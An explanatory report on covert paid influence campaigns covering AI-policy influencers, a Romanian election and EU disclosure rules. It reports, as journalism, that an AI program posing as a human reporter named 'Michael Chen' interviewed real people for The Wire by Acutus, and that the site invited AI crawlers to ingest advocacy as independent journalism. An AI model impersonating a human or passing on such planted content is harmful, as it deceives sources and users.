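The largest investigation appeared on 16 November 2026. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell looked at the links in influencers' posts instead of the wording. They led him to Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm that WIRED had written about in 2022. A typical link works like this:

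1. The influencer posts a shortened link, usually from the service bit.ly, which hides the final address.
2. The bit.ly link sends the reader's browser to mycreator.studio, a tracking address, with a code for the creator and the campaign.
3. That address sends the browser on to the article. The landing page's full address often includes a tag that gives "urban_legend" as the source of the visit.

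All this takes a fraction of a second, and the reader sees only the article. Urban Legend needs the middle step because it pays creators for "conversions", such as a click, a sign-up or a donation, and has to know whose link produced each one. These payment terms appear in an archived copy of its web app from December 2023. A firm that pays a flat fee per post, as Influenceable reportedly did, does not need such links, so an investigator would have to rely on the wording of the posts.

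Click tracking is routine, so the question is whether mycreator.studio belongs to Urban Legend. In 2022 WIRED reported that the firm used another web address, exc.to, and a creator who confirmed having a contract with Urban Legend had posted exc.to links. Dowdell found that those links already passed through mycreator.studio in 2021. He also found no landing page that named a different source without naming Urban Legend as well. A prankster could type a false tag into a link, but it is much harder to believe that someone did so across thousands of posts and also arranged the older connection through exc.to.

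Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with links that passed through mycreator.studio, most of them on subjects other than AI. At least two dozen campaigns concerned AI, counting each promoted page as one campaign. More than 80 influencers on X took part in these campaigns over more than a year, and the most recent campaign ended on 10 November. Most of their posts did not mention sponsorship.

The trail establishes that Urban Legend ran these campaigns (high confidence). The evidence that it paid the influencers is good but less direct. Kaya Jones, who shared over a hundred of the tracked links, invited her followers to become paid influencers and gave them a referral link to Urban Legend's site. But the links do not show what anyone earned, and under the 2023 terms an influencer whose followers never clicked might have earned nothing. Urban Legend declined to comment.

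### Who hired Urban Legend

Urban Legend uses a tracking code to identify which creator to pay and for which campaign. Outsiders cannot read a client's name from the code, so Dowdell had to infer the clients from other evidence, which varies a good deal.

The evidence of sponsorship is strongest for Build American AI, a dark-money group. An influencer labelled one post as an advertisement and named the group in it. Unless the influencer got the name wrong, Build American AI sponsored that campaign, but the label doesn't show who sponsored the others.

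Innovation Council Action is another dark-money group, with links to Sacks. Dowdell connects the group to some campaigns partly because they promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, its senior policy adviser. The group may well have paid for the promotion, but so might the outlet that published the articles or another organisation that liked them.

The evidence that Nvidia sponsored the campaigns is mostly that it benefited from them. They promoted its letter on open-weights AI (models that anyone can download), an interview with Huang, and chip sales to China. Nvidia might have paid for all of this promotion, but the Trump administration and its allies also wanted the chip sales.

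Each of the two dozen campaigns also needs its own attribution, because they may not share a sponsor. Many attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke". Build American AI would have been an unlikely sponsor of those attacks, since the wealthy backers linked to it include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Urban Legend seems to take clients with conflicting aims, and three of the promoted articles argued for caution about AI.

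Someone may also have paid for the articles themselves. Four of the five pieces on Trending Politics carried the label "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells advertisements in the form of editorials, ran an unsigned article praising the H200 sales, and Urban Legend created its first link to it within two and a half hours of publication. Lyceum launched in June 2026, and every unsigned policy editorial from its first two months matched an Urban Legend campaign. None of the three sites replied to Dowdell. Their invoices would show who bought the articles, or at least which agency did.

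### The offer to Taylor Lorenz

A sponsor was much easier to trace in May 2026, when a marketing agency tried to recruit a journalist. The agency offered Taylor Lorenz, who writes about influencers and politics, money to spread Build American AI's message about Chinese technology, and she reported the campaign in WIRED. According to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, the agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, said the aim was to make Americans see China's progress in AI as a threat to their safety and well-being. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* lists jobs, data privacy and national security among the suggested themes.

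According to the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026), the agencies sought "left-of-center" influencers whose audiences were interested in family and lifestyle, and the advertisements did not disclose who funded them. Tech Oversight opposes the large technology companies, but it was summarising Lorenz's article. It added that a Republican operative had answered WIRED's request for comment.

The agency told Lorenz whom it was working for, so she did not need tracking codes. Recruiting is a weak point in any secret influencer campaign because the agency has to approach many people who may refuse, and each of them learns something about the client. Urban Legend's influencers may know less, since a creator who picks a link from a menu does not need to know who paid for it.

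Build American AI is the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a $125 million super PAC that opposes state regulation of AI. The super PAC's main funders are OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Critics often call Leading the Future OpenAI's super PAC, a description OpenAI rejects. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company had no corporate affiliation with either group and had given them no funding, and in June OpenAI added that Brockman's support was personal.

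Some evidence points to OpenAI itself. Chris Lehane, its chief lobbyist, helped set up the super PAC, although he says he has no part in its daily work or decisions. Obsolete also reports that Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a reporter in June. OpenAI denied that too. Leamer is in a position to know, but he may have worded the message loosely, and only the nonprofit's financial records would settle the matter. Public evidence shows that OpenAI's president helped pay for this network, but not that the company did.

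Obsolete also describes later work in which Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them and posted violent images. If the connection is right, "John Doomer" is a different kind of proxy from a paid influencer, because both its views and its independence were fake.

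### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, received an email from a reporter named Michael Chen, asking for comment on a Tennessee AI bill for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Chen offered only a written exchange. Calvin sent the email to Johnston, who could find no such reporter. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, 2026) gives the fullest account of what he found.

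The site launched on 29 December 2025 and had published 94 articles without naming a writer or an editor. Johnston ran them through Pangram, an AI detector, which classed 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated and three articles as human-written.

The site's code was better evidence. The site sent every visitor's browser the code for its private editing page, which included a box for background information for the AI and a button marked "Generate Story Draft". Other fields referred to an "AI interviewer", so Michael Chen was probably a program. A second public address returned the editing history of every article. In the median case, someone dealt with all the problems the automated reviewer had raised within 44 seconds of dealing with the first, and published the article 10 seconds after dealing with the last. The reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision,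 but the site published them anyway.

Real people answered the program's questions. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with what he thought was a group of independent journalists.

None of this identified the operator, but other evidence led Johnston to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm in New Hampshire. Only four posts on X had linked to the site, and Novus's president, Patrick Hynes, had written or shared two of them. One article on the site quoted Hynes. Johnston judged that more than a third of the articles read like advocacy for particular interests, and some of these interests matched Novus's published client list. For example, the site attacked pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run prescription drug plans, shortly before Trump signed a law to reform them. The drug makers'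 trade group, which had lobbied for that law, is a Novus client.

This is a reasonable circumstantial case that Novus ran the site (moderate confidence). Johnston had no record of a registration or payment linking Novus to the site, and a firm that only supplied material to it might have left similar traces.

The evidence linking Novus to the super PAC was weaker. About 15% of the articles were about AI, and those echoed Leading the Future's arguments. Novus's client list includes Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future. But the list doesn't show what each client bought, and Novus might have done entirely different work for Targeted Victory. Johnston wrote that the super PAC "appears" to be funding the site, and Futurism called the connection "not a smoking gun".

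Leading the Future then confirmed that one of its contractors had used the site, which Johnston had been unable to prove. In a statement that Obsolete reproduces, the super PAC said that it had not known of the site until the article appeared, that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and that it had dropped the vendor. It did not name the vendor in the statement or say whether its money paid for any articles. Leading the Future may have been a sponsor that paid without giving instructions, an arrangement that lets a client benefit from the work and blame the vendor for it.

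Some later accounts go further than the evidence supports. Tech Oversight wrote that Leading the Future was behind the site, and Obsolete wrote that Johnston had caught Build American AI paying the contractor, but Johnston's article did not go that far. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* and Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) set out his reasoning more carefully, but both rely on his article, so they don't corroborate it.

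The site's intended audience is unclear, since almost nobody on X linked to it. It offered its articles free to other publishers and had files inviting AI companies' programs to read it, one of which described the site as independent journalism. Johnston takes this as a sign that its makers meant AI models to read the articles. If so, a chatbot might later repeat them to users who had never heard of Acutus.

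### What the platforms require

Federal election law does not require influencers to label paid political posts. The Federal Trade Commission's endorsement rules cover products and services, which may be why Wall Street Mav and Defiant L's labelled their posts about a film. Federal lobbying law covers contact with officials, not payments to people who urge the public to oppose a bill. For posts like those about the chip bill, disclosure therefore depends largely on platform rules, which differed considerably as of 2025.

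TikTok had the strictest policy. It bans political advertising, including payments to creators for political posts. A $5,000 video about the danger of Chinese AI could break this rule, but only if TikTok treated the message as political rather than as general commentary on technology.

Meta lets creators take money for political posts on Facebook and Instagram if they use its paid partnership label, which names the sponsor. It applied this rule to US campaigns in February 2020, after Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign paid popular Instagram accounts to post memes. A sponsor that pays Meta to promote a political post as an ad must also verify its identity and say who paid.

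YouTube requires creators to tick a box if a video includes paid promotion. Viewers then see a brief notice at the start that does not name the payer. X asks people in paid partnerships to disclose them clearly, under a policy aimed mainly at products. Its rules on political advertising apply to ads that X itself sells.

All these rules depend on the creator's honesty, because platforms do not see agencies' payments to creators. Platforms could still do more. Dowdell, working from outside X, found thousands of posts through one tracking address, which X could search for in seconds.

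Rules against fake accounts help little because they mainly concern identity. Loomer and Parscale post as themselves. Wall Street Mav uses a pseudonym, which X permits, and the account is not a persona if a real person uses it to give their own views. Meta could argue that a hidden sponsor makes a burst of paid posts coordinated inauthentic behaviour, but it usually applies that ban to networks of false identities.

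X's written rules are broader. They have prohibited paying people to amplify material artificially, even if each person uses only one genuine account. A paid influencer could argue that the opinion is sincere and the followers are real, and X would have to decide whether a fee alone makes the post artificial. The decision is easier for invented accounts, such as the hundreds that defended Huang in November 2026, according to Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*.

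## Romania's 2024 election and the EU's rules on political advertising

TikTok already banned political advertising when Călin Georgescu won the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024, largely through TikTok videos. Georgescu, a far-right independent, had polled below 1% at the start of that month and at 10.6% in the last polls. On 24 November he took 22.94% of the vote against 12 opponents. He had declared zero campaign spending.

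On 4 December officials published declassified intelligence files alleging a covert campaign on Georgescu's behalf. Two days later the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the vote (Albert, 2024, *TikTok and the Romanian elections*). The court objected to undeclared funding and to the opaque use of digital technology and AI. Georgescu could not stand in the May 2025 rerun, which Nicușor Dan won.

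### How the videos spread

Georgescu's supporters organised much of the work on the messaging app Telegram. The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) describes a channel called Propagator, which gave subscribers ready-made videos, hashtags and strings of emoji. It also taught them to screen-record and alter clips so that TikTok would treat the copies as original. TikTok told the authorities that 1,183 accounts had used the hashtag #CG11 in every video they posted. It found that 76 of these existed only to promote Georgescu and linked most of the others to real people posting voluntarily. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) counted 1.4 billion views for the campaign's top dozen hashtags, in Romania and abroad, and pointed out that such coordination is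 not inherently illegal.

The evidence on fake accounts is less consistent. The intelligence service described a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that were almost silent until 11 November, then became active together. Each had its own IP address, which the service took as a sign of careful disguise because cheap bot networks usually share addresses. But 25,000 real people would also have separate addresses, so the simultaneous start is better evidence. The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note*, also declassified, found no artificial amplification on TikTok before 24 November and placed the big surge in views after the vote. The ministry may have looked only at view counts, but the government published both findings without reconciling them.

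TikTok later reported a network of 27,217 accounts that had posted comments promoting Georgescu and AUR, a nationalist party, through a seller of fake engagement. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) dates that activity to December 2024, so it may not be the network that the intelligence service described. TikTok's finding does not identify the seller's customer.

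### Bogdan Peșchir's gifts

The best-documented money came from Bogdan Peșchir, a cryptocurrency trader from Brașov who used the TikTok name "bogpr". Viewers of a TikTok live broadcast can buy virtual coins and spend them on animated gifts for the broadcaster, who can exchange the gifts for cash. According to *Did Romania's "King of TikTok" Really Sway a Presidential Election?* (Weinglass, 2026), the most expensive gifts cost hundreds of dollars, and TikTok keeps about half.

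On 28 November, four days after the vote, TikTok confirmed to the authorities that Peșchir was behind "bogpr" and that he had paid $381,000 in the previous month to users promoting Georgescu. If TikTok kept its usual share, about $190,000 of that reached them. TikTok could answer quickly because this money, unlike an agency's fees, had passed through its own gift system.

Police arrested Peșchir in March 2025. Prosecutors then accused him of bribing 265 voters with $879,000 in TikTok gifts and $80,000 sent through the payment app Revolut, according to the think tank CEPA. *Bogdan Peșchir, finanțatorul campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu* (Ilie, 2026) reports that they sent him for trial on 9 October 2026 for 874 acts of voter bribery. Știrile ProTV's *SURSE* (2026), citing unnamed sources, puts the sum in the indictment at just over $290,000. Prosecutors have probably kept only the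 gifts they think they can tie to votes.

According to the same sources, the indictment describes three methods. Peșchir paid influencers with large followings, who promoted Georgescu in their broadcasts. He sent gifts to ordinary users until they came to expect one for supporting the candidate. He also transferred money to people who promised to bring others to vote. One user offered to take 200 or 300 people to the polls if Peșchir sent gifts during his broadcast.

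Peșchir does not deny sending the gifts, but he says he never made them conditional on anyone's political opinion or asked anyone to vote for a particular candidate. Some of his messages support this. When an influencer who had spent 22 years in prison offered to mobilise his community, Peșchir answered that he had no plan to pay anyone, though he also sent the man gifts worth $4,207. Police found that he had searched online for "election bribery" and for Romania's campaign finance law, which he says he did to avoid breaking that law. Prosecutors read the careful wording of his messages as concealment. The gifts fit either reading, and the prosecution's case probably depends on what the recipients understood them to be for.

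The transcripts published in October 2026 bear on whether Georgescu's campaign knew. Mediafax's *„Le-am dat șah-mat la TikTok. Punem președinte nou* (2026) reports that Peșchir offered his help, saying he had ideas and a lot of money, and that both Georgescu and his campaign coordinator heard of the offer. Pricop (2026), in *Stenograme din dosarul finanțatorului campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu*, reports a message to Peșchir from the candidate's own account: "I'm deleting the conversation. I advise you to do the same." Peșchir told prosecutors that he did not know Georgescu and had tried and failed to reach him. Someone with access to the account clearly replied to Peșchir, but it may not have been Georgescu, who has said that he does not know any of the TikTok influencers. The New York Sun's *Russia, in a Startling Case of Politics by TikTok, Creates a Candidate* quotes Georgescu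 as calling the release of the files an action by the state "against a candidate to stop him from running".

It is also unclear whether Peșchir was spending his own money. The intelligence service wrote that his standard of living did not match his company's business, and investigators found about $7 million in his cryptocurrency accounts. He says he earned the money by trading and that nobody directs him. The original investigation included money laundering, but Buciu (2026) reports in *Stenograme* that prosecutors split the bribery case from the rest. A conviction for bribery would therefore establish that Peșchir paid for votes, but not that the money was his.

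### The hashtag bought for the National Liberal Party

About 130 influencers posted videos describing the qualities of an ideal president, without naming one, under a hashtag that means "balance and verticality". Comments beneath the videos then named Georgescu. The Interior Ministry thought that fake accounts wrote some of these comments and that most of the influencers did not know whom they were helping. An online marketplace for small influencers paid them 400 lei (about €80) per 20,000 followers. The ministry described the company that placed the order as "possibly fake" and said the company could no longer be found.

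The ministry compared this with a Russian campaign in Ukraine that had also used small influencers, scripts and set hashtags. The similarity is weak evidence of Russian sponsorship, because commercial marketing campaigns use the same methods. Within weeks the investigative site Snoop.ro reported a different sponsor. Its source at the tax authority said that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for the campaign. The source was shocked that public money given to the party had promoted a rival of its own candidate, Nicolae Ciucă. According to Euronews (2024), the party's contractor, Kensington Communication, had picked the 130 influencers, and the videos drew 2.4 million views.

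Kensington did not deny running a campaign for the party, but said it had chosen a different hashtag, ending in "seriousness", and that someone changed the last word on the FameUp marketplace without its involvement. Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu* reports that Kensington announced a criminal complaint and said it knew of no request from the party for changes. IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals* describes the campaign as intended to win votes for pro-Western candidates.

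The party probably paid for the videos (moderate confidence). The tax source is anonymous, but Kensington's statement confirms the contract. The party is much less likely to have meant to help Georgescu. Because the script described an unnamed ideal candidate, comments naming Georgescu under each video were enough to link it to him. FameUp's records should show who edited the order, which would help settle whether someone hijacked the campaign.

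FameUp also appears in the intelligence service's note, which says that Georgescu's promoters used it to pay influencers. The note adds that a South African company, FA Agency, emailed Romanian influencers offering €1,000 to share a video. It does not name the agency's client.

| Activity | Operator | Who paid | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts during live broadcasts | Peșchir | Peşchir's account; the origin of the money is unproven | His cryptocurrency and bank records |
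| "Balance and verticality" videos | Kensington, through FameUp | Probably the National Liberal Party | FameUp's record of who changed the hashtag |
| €1,000 offers by email | FA Agency | Unknown | The agency's contracts |
| 27,217 commenting accounts | A seller of fake engagement | Unknown | The seller's orders |

### The evidence about Russia

In September 2025 the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, said that Russia had influenced the election through a large online campaign. He cited four companies with clear links to Russia, which had aimed messages at Romanians during the campaign, according to Romania Insider's *Romania's cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025). Investigators had traced the messages' themes, such as religion, nostalgia and alternative medicine, to 2022. On the same day prosecutors sent Georgescu to trial on a separate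 charge of complicity in an attempted coup.

This is evidence that Russian-linked firms tried to influence Romanian opinion, and perhaps that they prepared an audience for someone like Georgescu, but it does not connect them to the payments. President Dan, who blames Russia, acknowledged in late 2025 that the authorities did not know who had designed the strategy and knew very little about the flow of money, including Peșchir's. VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, had also noted in 2025 that nobody had yet proved the Russian influence suggested by the intelligence files. Prosecutors have asked at least three foreign partners for help tracing the funds.

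The campaign's total cost is also unknown. Dan Sucu, a Romanian business leader, estimated that it was at least €50 million, based on what such reach would normally cost. The payments that investigators have made public come to a small fraction of that. Either most of the money is still hidden, or volunteers and TikTok's recommendations produced most of the reach for free.

### How much of it was AI-made

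People made most of the documented content. They included the 130 paid influencers, the more than 250 influencers who received Peșchir's gifts over ten months, and the volunteers who copied videos from Telegram. Neither the Interior Ministry's note nor the intelligence service's note mentions AI-made content. The 25,000 accounts, if they were fake, mainly supplied likes, views and comments, which software could produce long before generative AI.

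Most of the evidence of AI use comes from elsewhere. Florența spoke of an "inflation" of AI-made messages online, and Weinglass describes Facebook groups with pictures of apparently AI-generated villagers proud of living in the countryside. Some of these groups later promoted Georgescu. Neither Florența nor Weinglass gives a count from which to calculate a percentage. AI was marginal to the part of the campaign that investigators have traced to named people.

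### Who must disclose what under the EU regulation

The EU adopted a regulation on political advertising eight months before the Romanian vote, but most of it has applied only since 10 October 2025. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defines a sponsor as the person or body at whose request or on whose behalf someone prepares or spreads a political advertisement. The advertisement's transparency notice must name the sponsor, the payer if that is someone else, and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, such as the owner of a front organisation.

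A message is political advertising if it comes from a party, candidate or campaign organisation, or from someone acting for one, unless it is purely private or commercial. A message from anyone else counts if it is "liable and designed" to influence an election or a legislative process and is normally a paid service, in-house work or part of an advertising campaign. Paid posts against a bill like the AI OVERWATCH Act would therefore count in the EU, although they escape US disclosure law. Opinions expressed in a personal capacity are exempt.

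The duties follow the money down the chain. Suppose that a party hires an agency, which hires an influencer.

1. The agency must ask the party whether the work is political advertising, and the party must answer truthfully.
2. The agency must record who the sponsor is, how much it charged, and whether the money was public or private and came from inside or outside the EU. It must keep these records for seven years.
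3. The agency must pass this information to whoever publishes the post, in this case the influencer.
4. The influencer must label the post as a political advertisement, name the sponsor, and provide or link to the notice with the amounts paid. If the information is incomplete and nobody can correct it promptly, the influencer must not publish the post.

The smallest businesses are exempt from the record-keeping if advertising is only a minor sideline. A café owner who accepts one advertising fee might qualify, but a full-time influencer would not. In the three months before an election, nobody may sell these services to a sponsor from outside the EU, unless the sponsor is a foreign resident with the right to vote in that election.

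National authorities can demand documents from sponsors and agencies, and can inspect an agency's premises or ask a court to authorise an inspection. They can therefore obtain the payment records that Dowdell lacked when he tried to identify Urban Legend's clients. Fines can reach 6% of annual income, budget or worldwide turnover, which is a serious threat to a large agency. But an influencer who earns €30,000 a year risks at most €1,800, and a front organisation with a budget of €200,000 risks at most €12,000. A sponsor who badly wants secrecy might accept such a fine as a campaign expense.

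The regulation would have helped most with the Romanian hashtag campaign. Kensington would have had to send the National Liberal Party's name through FameUp to all 130 influencers, and each influencer would have had to display it. With the videos labelled as the party's advertisements, changing one word of the hashtag would not have made them look like advertisements for Georgescu. FA Agency would have had to name its client and could not lawfully have worked for a non-EU sponsor so close to the vote, but it is based in South Africa and may be hard to punish.

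The regulation would have done much less about Peșchir's gifts. He is Romanian, so the ban on foreign sponsors would not have applied to him. If the gifts were payment for promotion, he was a sponsor and the influencers would have had to label the promotion for their viewers. If he was rewarding people he liked, their opinions were personal and exempt. An advertising regulator would have to decide which was true, the same question the criminal court faces.

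### What platforms must do under the Digital Services Act

A platform that hosts a post for free does not provide a political advertising service, so the duty to label an influencer's undisclosed advertisement falls on the influencer. The platform's responsibilities come mainly from the Digital Services Act, which applied throughout the Romanian campaign. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for elections. They must also act on reports of illegal content, keep a searchable archive of advertisements and give researchers access to publicly visible data, but they do not have to establish who paid for a user's post.

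On 20 November 2024, during the campaign, Romania's election authorities ordered the removal of Georgescu's campaign material that lacked the identification code required by Romanian law. TikTok confirmed two days later that it had blocked the posts in Romania. The intelligence service said later checks found such material still available on election day, and that TikTok had been classifying posts from the pro-Georgescu network as entertainment.

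The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 17 December 2024 over whether TikTok had managed the election risks properly. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, according to G4Media's *European Commission opens investigation into TikTok over Romania's presidential elections*. In January 2026 the Commission was still collecting evidence, and Romanian members of the European Parliament complained that it was slow. In February a spokesperson called TikTok "extremely cooperative", according to Reuters' *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU's probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says* (2026). TikTok has since changed how it detects and labels political accounts. It admits that people attempted manipulation, but says the networks it removed supported a range of candidates, not only Georgescu.

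In a separate case, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's advertising archive broke the Act. The news report *TikTok breached EU advertising transparency laws, commission says* quotes a spokesperson saying that this did not prejudge the Romanian investigation. Even a better archive would not have shown Peșchir's gifts or the FameUp videos, because nobody had bought them from TikTok as advertisements.

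Outside researchers have also struggled to get data. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation that monitors elections, applied to X for access in April 2024 and sued after more than six months without a conclusive answer. A Berlin court recognised that researchers can enforce their right to data access in national courts. The group reports that TikTok lets non-academic researchers test only small samples and take away only totals that the company has reviewed. Totals can show that a hashtag surged, but tracing an operator usually requires knowing which accounts posted and when.

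### Meta and Google leave political advertising

Google announced in November 2024, and Meta in July 2025, that they would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU before the regulation applied. Both called its requirements unworkable or too uncertain. Some campaigners shared the concern. *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, an encyclopedia article on the regulation, cites complaints that its definitions are too broad and might discourage speech about subjects such as abortion.

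A campaign that can't buy labelled advertisements on Facebook or YouTube will probably spend some of that money on influencers. Romania gives some support for this, because paid political content still reached TikTok despite its ban on political advertising. The money went through gifts and an influencer marketplace, where the platform attached no label. But the Romanian sponsors had other reasons to prefer those routes, and a sponsor who wanted to hide would not have bought a labelled advertisement anyway. An ordinary party might instead move its money to television, posters or the staff who run its official accounts. Campaign spending records from before and after October 2025 could show whether money moved to influencers, if they listed influencer fees separately.

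The loss of information is more certain than any shift in spending. EPDE's *The inauthentic network industry on TikTok* (2025), a report from a network of European election observers, found that Meta's and Google's advertising archives gave fairly good access to information about campaigns, while TikTok's did not. Meta and Google, the companies whose records journalists could use, have left the market. The regulation still applies to paid influencer posts on their platforms, but regulators now have to find those posts without an advertising record to start from.

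### The 735 accounts posing as parties and candidates

Democracy Reporting International's *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025) describes 735 TikTok accounts that the group reported to the company during elections in 2024 and 2025. They posed as official accounts of parties, politicians or governments, without saying that they were fan pages or parodies, and had more than 6 million followers in total. Most imitated the far right. In Germany's 2025 election, 95 of the 138 accounts the group found posed as the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), several with names like "afd.deutschland" followed by a number. Georgescu was the most imitated in Romania's rerun, with 86 accounts, although he was barred from standing. The group suggests that these accounts were using his popularity to help George Simion, his political successor.

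TikTok removed about 580 of the 735 accounts (78.9%) for breaking its rules, such as those on impersonation and violent content. Democracy Reporting International thought that similar designs and content suggested some coordination, but it could not confirm this and did not identify an operator or a sponsor.

TikTok could remove an account without knowing who was behind it. The advertising regulation is harder to apply, because its duties depend on who was posting and why. If party staff ran an account as part of their jobs, or the party paid outsiders to run it, its posts were political advertising and needed a label. An unpaid supporter who copied the party's logo would have broken TikTok's rules but could claim the regulation's exemption for personal opinions, although it is doubtful whether someone posing as a party speaks in a personal capacity.

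Some of this posting is paid. During the 2024 European elections, the same group found a Telegram channel run by members of the AfD's youth wing, who advised people on how to avoid suspension from TikTok and offered money and other rewards for posting. Under the regulation, that would now look like a sponsor hiring publishers. But investigators would need the channel's messages to prove it, since the TikTok accounts would look like volunteers' accounts.

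Removal can also destroy evidence. The regulation requires publishers who take down a political advertisement to keep its transparency information available for seven years, but an account that never declared its posts as advertising has no such information. Once the account is gone, outsiders have only the screenshots and lists that someone made beforehand.

### The Hungarian videos

Pro-government groups in Hungary put out AI-made videos before the parliamentary election of April 2026, six months after the regulation began to apply. Whether such a video counts as political advertising depends on the group's relationship to the governing party, not on the use of AI. Under the regulation, an organisation is a political actor if it exists solely to influence an election or is connected, even indirectly, with a party's activities. Videos from such a group need a label naming the group and whoever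 controls it, even if its own staff made them with a cheap AI tool and nobody bought any advertising space. If a private supporter made a similar video alone and without pay, it would be exempt.

Even an honest notice would be less informative for AI-made videos than for older kinds of advertising. It has to state how much money changed hands, which helps show a campaign's size when a sponsor pays actors and buys airtime. But a group that generates its own videos and posts them for free could truthfully report a very small sum, however many people watched.

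Enforcement may be the larger problem. The member state where the publisher is based is responsible for the case, so complaints about a Hungarian group go to a Hungarian authority. The regulation requires the authorities supervising such groups to be fully independent of political pressure, but each country's government designates them. If another member state suspects a breach on its territory, it can notify the Hungarian authority, which has a month to respond. The Commission can investigate the platforms that carried the videos under the Digital Services Act, but it has no power under the advertising regulation to fine the groups that made them.

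## Stoic in 2024 and the pro-Nvidia accounts of 2026

Meta can take down a covert network without knowing who paid for it, as TikTok could when it removed the accounts posing as parties and candidates. Meta's main rule against covert campaigns lets its staff act on the deception alone.

### Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Facebook, as Meta was then called, developed the rule after the 2016 US election. In September 2017 it disclosed that about 470 fake accounts and pages, which it linked to the Internet Research Agency, had spent roughly $100,000 on ads. Most of the ads broke no content rule, and Facebook would have left up the same words about immigration or gun rights if an American had posted them. The problem was that people in an office in St Petersburg were posing as Texans and Black activists.

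The company began calling such cases coordinated inauthentic behaviour in 2018. Nathaniel Gleicher, then its head of cybersecurity policy, described this as groups of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. A policy update in October 2019 defined inauthentic behaviour more exactly, as using accounts, pages or groups to mislead people or the company about who is behind them, what they are for, where their content comes from or how popular it is. It becomes coordinated inauthentic behaviour if several accounts do this together and fake accounts are central to the operation.

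If a housing charity asks 300 members to post the same complaint on the same afternoon, the posts are coordinated, but the rule does not apply because the members are real. If one member also posts from a second profile under a false name, Facebook can delete that profile and leave the rest alone. If 250 of the 300 accounts are fake, the campaign depends on them, and Facebook can remove the whole network, including the charity's genuine page if it took part.

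How much Meta removes also depends on who is responsible. In a domestic campaign with no government involved, it removes the fake accounts and the real ones that directly took part. If a government or a foreign operator is behind the campaign, it removes everything connected with the operation and the people and organisations that ran it. Meta's investigators therefore have a reason to look for the operator, but they can remove the fake accounts before they identify who it is.

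When the company judges conduct, it doesn't have to decide whether a claim about Gaza or chip exports is true, and it can apply the same test to every side. The test also works fairly well on generated text, because rewording a comment doesn't change who runs the account. But outsiders can't check the result. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek complained in 2020 that it was unclear where ordinary online organising ended and coordinated inauthentic behaviour began. Because the rule targets fake accounts, it rarely applies to paid influencers such as Urban Legend's.

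### What a takedown report discloses

Facebook deletes hundreds of millions of fake accounts in a typical quarter, nearly all of them automatically and without comment. Takedowns for coordinated inauthentic behaviour are much rarer and need human investigators. Meta has described these cases in public reports, monthly from 2020 and later quarterly. A typical entry gives the number of accounts, pages and groups, their followers and any ad spending. It also lists the network's country of origin and the countries it targeted, summarises its themes and includes sample posts. If Meta's investigators have linked the network to a company or government, Meta names it in the entry.

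The entry seldom names a client. In February 2020 Facebook removed a network run from India that posted about Gulf politics and the 2022 football World Cup in Qatar. Facebook linked the network to aRep Global, an Indian marketing firm, but did not say who had hired the firm. Graphika, which analyses online networks, published its own study of the accounts, an outside check that Meta has sometimes allowed.

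Four years later, researchers exposed dozens of Facebook pages carrying more than 900 advertisements against Qatar. Meta told AFP that the activity came from Vietnam (Al-Monitor, 2024). That was presumably the location of the operators rather than the sponsor, since it is hard to see why anyone in Vietnam would pay to isolate Qatar. Meta also said that it had removed the network nearly two months earlier and would publish its findings in August. Without the researchers' disclosure, people who saw the advertisements would have waited about three months to learn that the campaign was fake.

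### What X and TikTok prohibit and publish

TikTok's rule on what it calls covert influence operations is similar to Meta's. It covers networks of accounts that work together to mislead people or TikTok's systems and to influence public discussion. TikTok publishes a short entry on each network it removes, giving the number of accounts and followers, where the network operated from, its audience and the views it promoted. Most entries do not name an operator.

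X has no separate category for such networks and relies on its general bans on fake identities and artificial amplification. As Twitter, it disclosed more than its rivals. From 2018 it released archives of posts from networks it attributed to states, so anyone could test its conclusions. The releases ended after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022.

X still announces some cases. In August 2026 it said it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (Moon, 2026) reports that about 200 of them, or one in a thousand, allegedly concentrated on attacking AI data centres. The data centres still made the headlines, including that of TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. "Chinese" refers to where the accounts came from. A bot farm that size probably has many customers, and the 200 accounts could have been working for any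 of them, or for nobody if they were joining a popular argument to build an audience.

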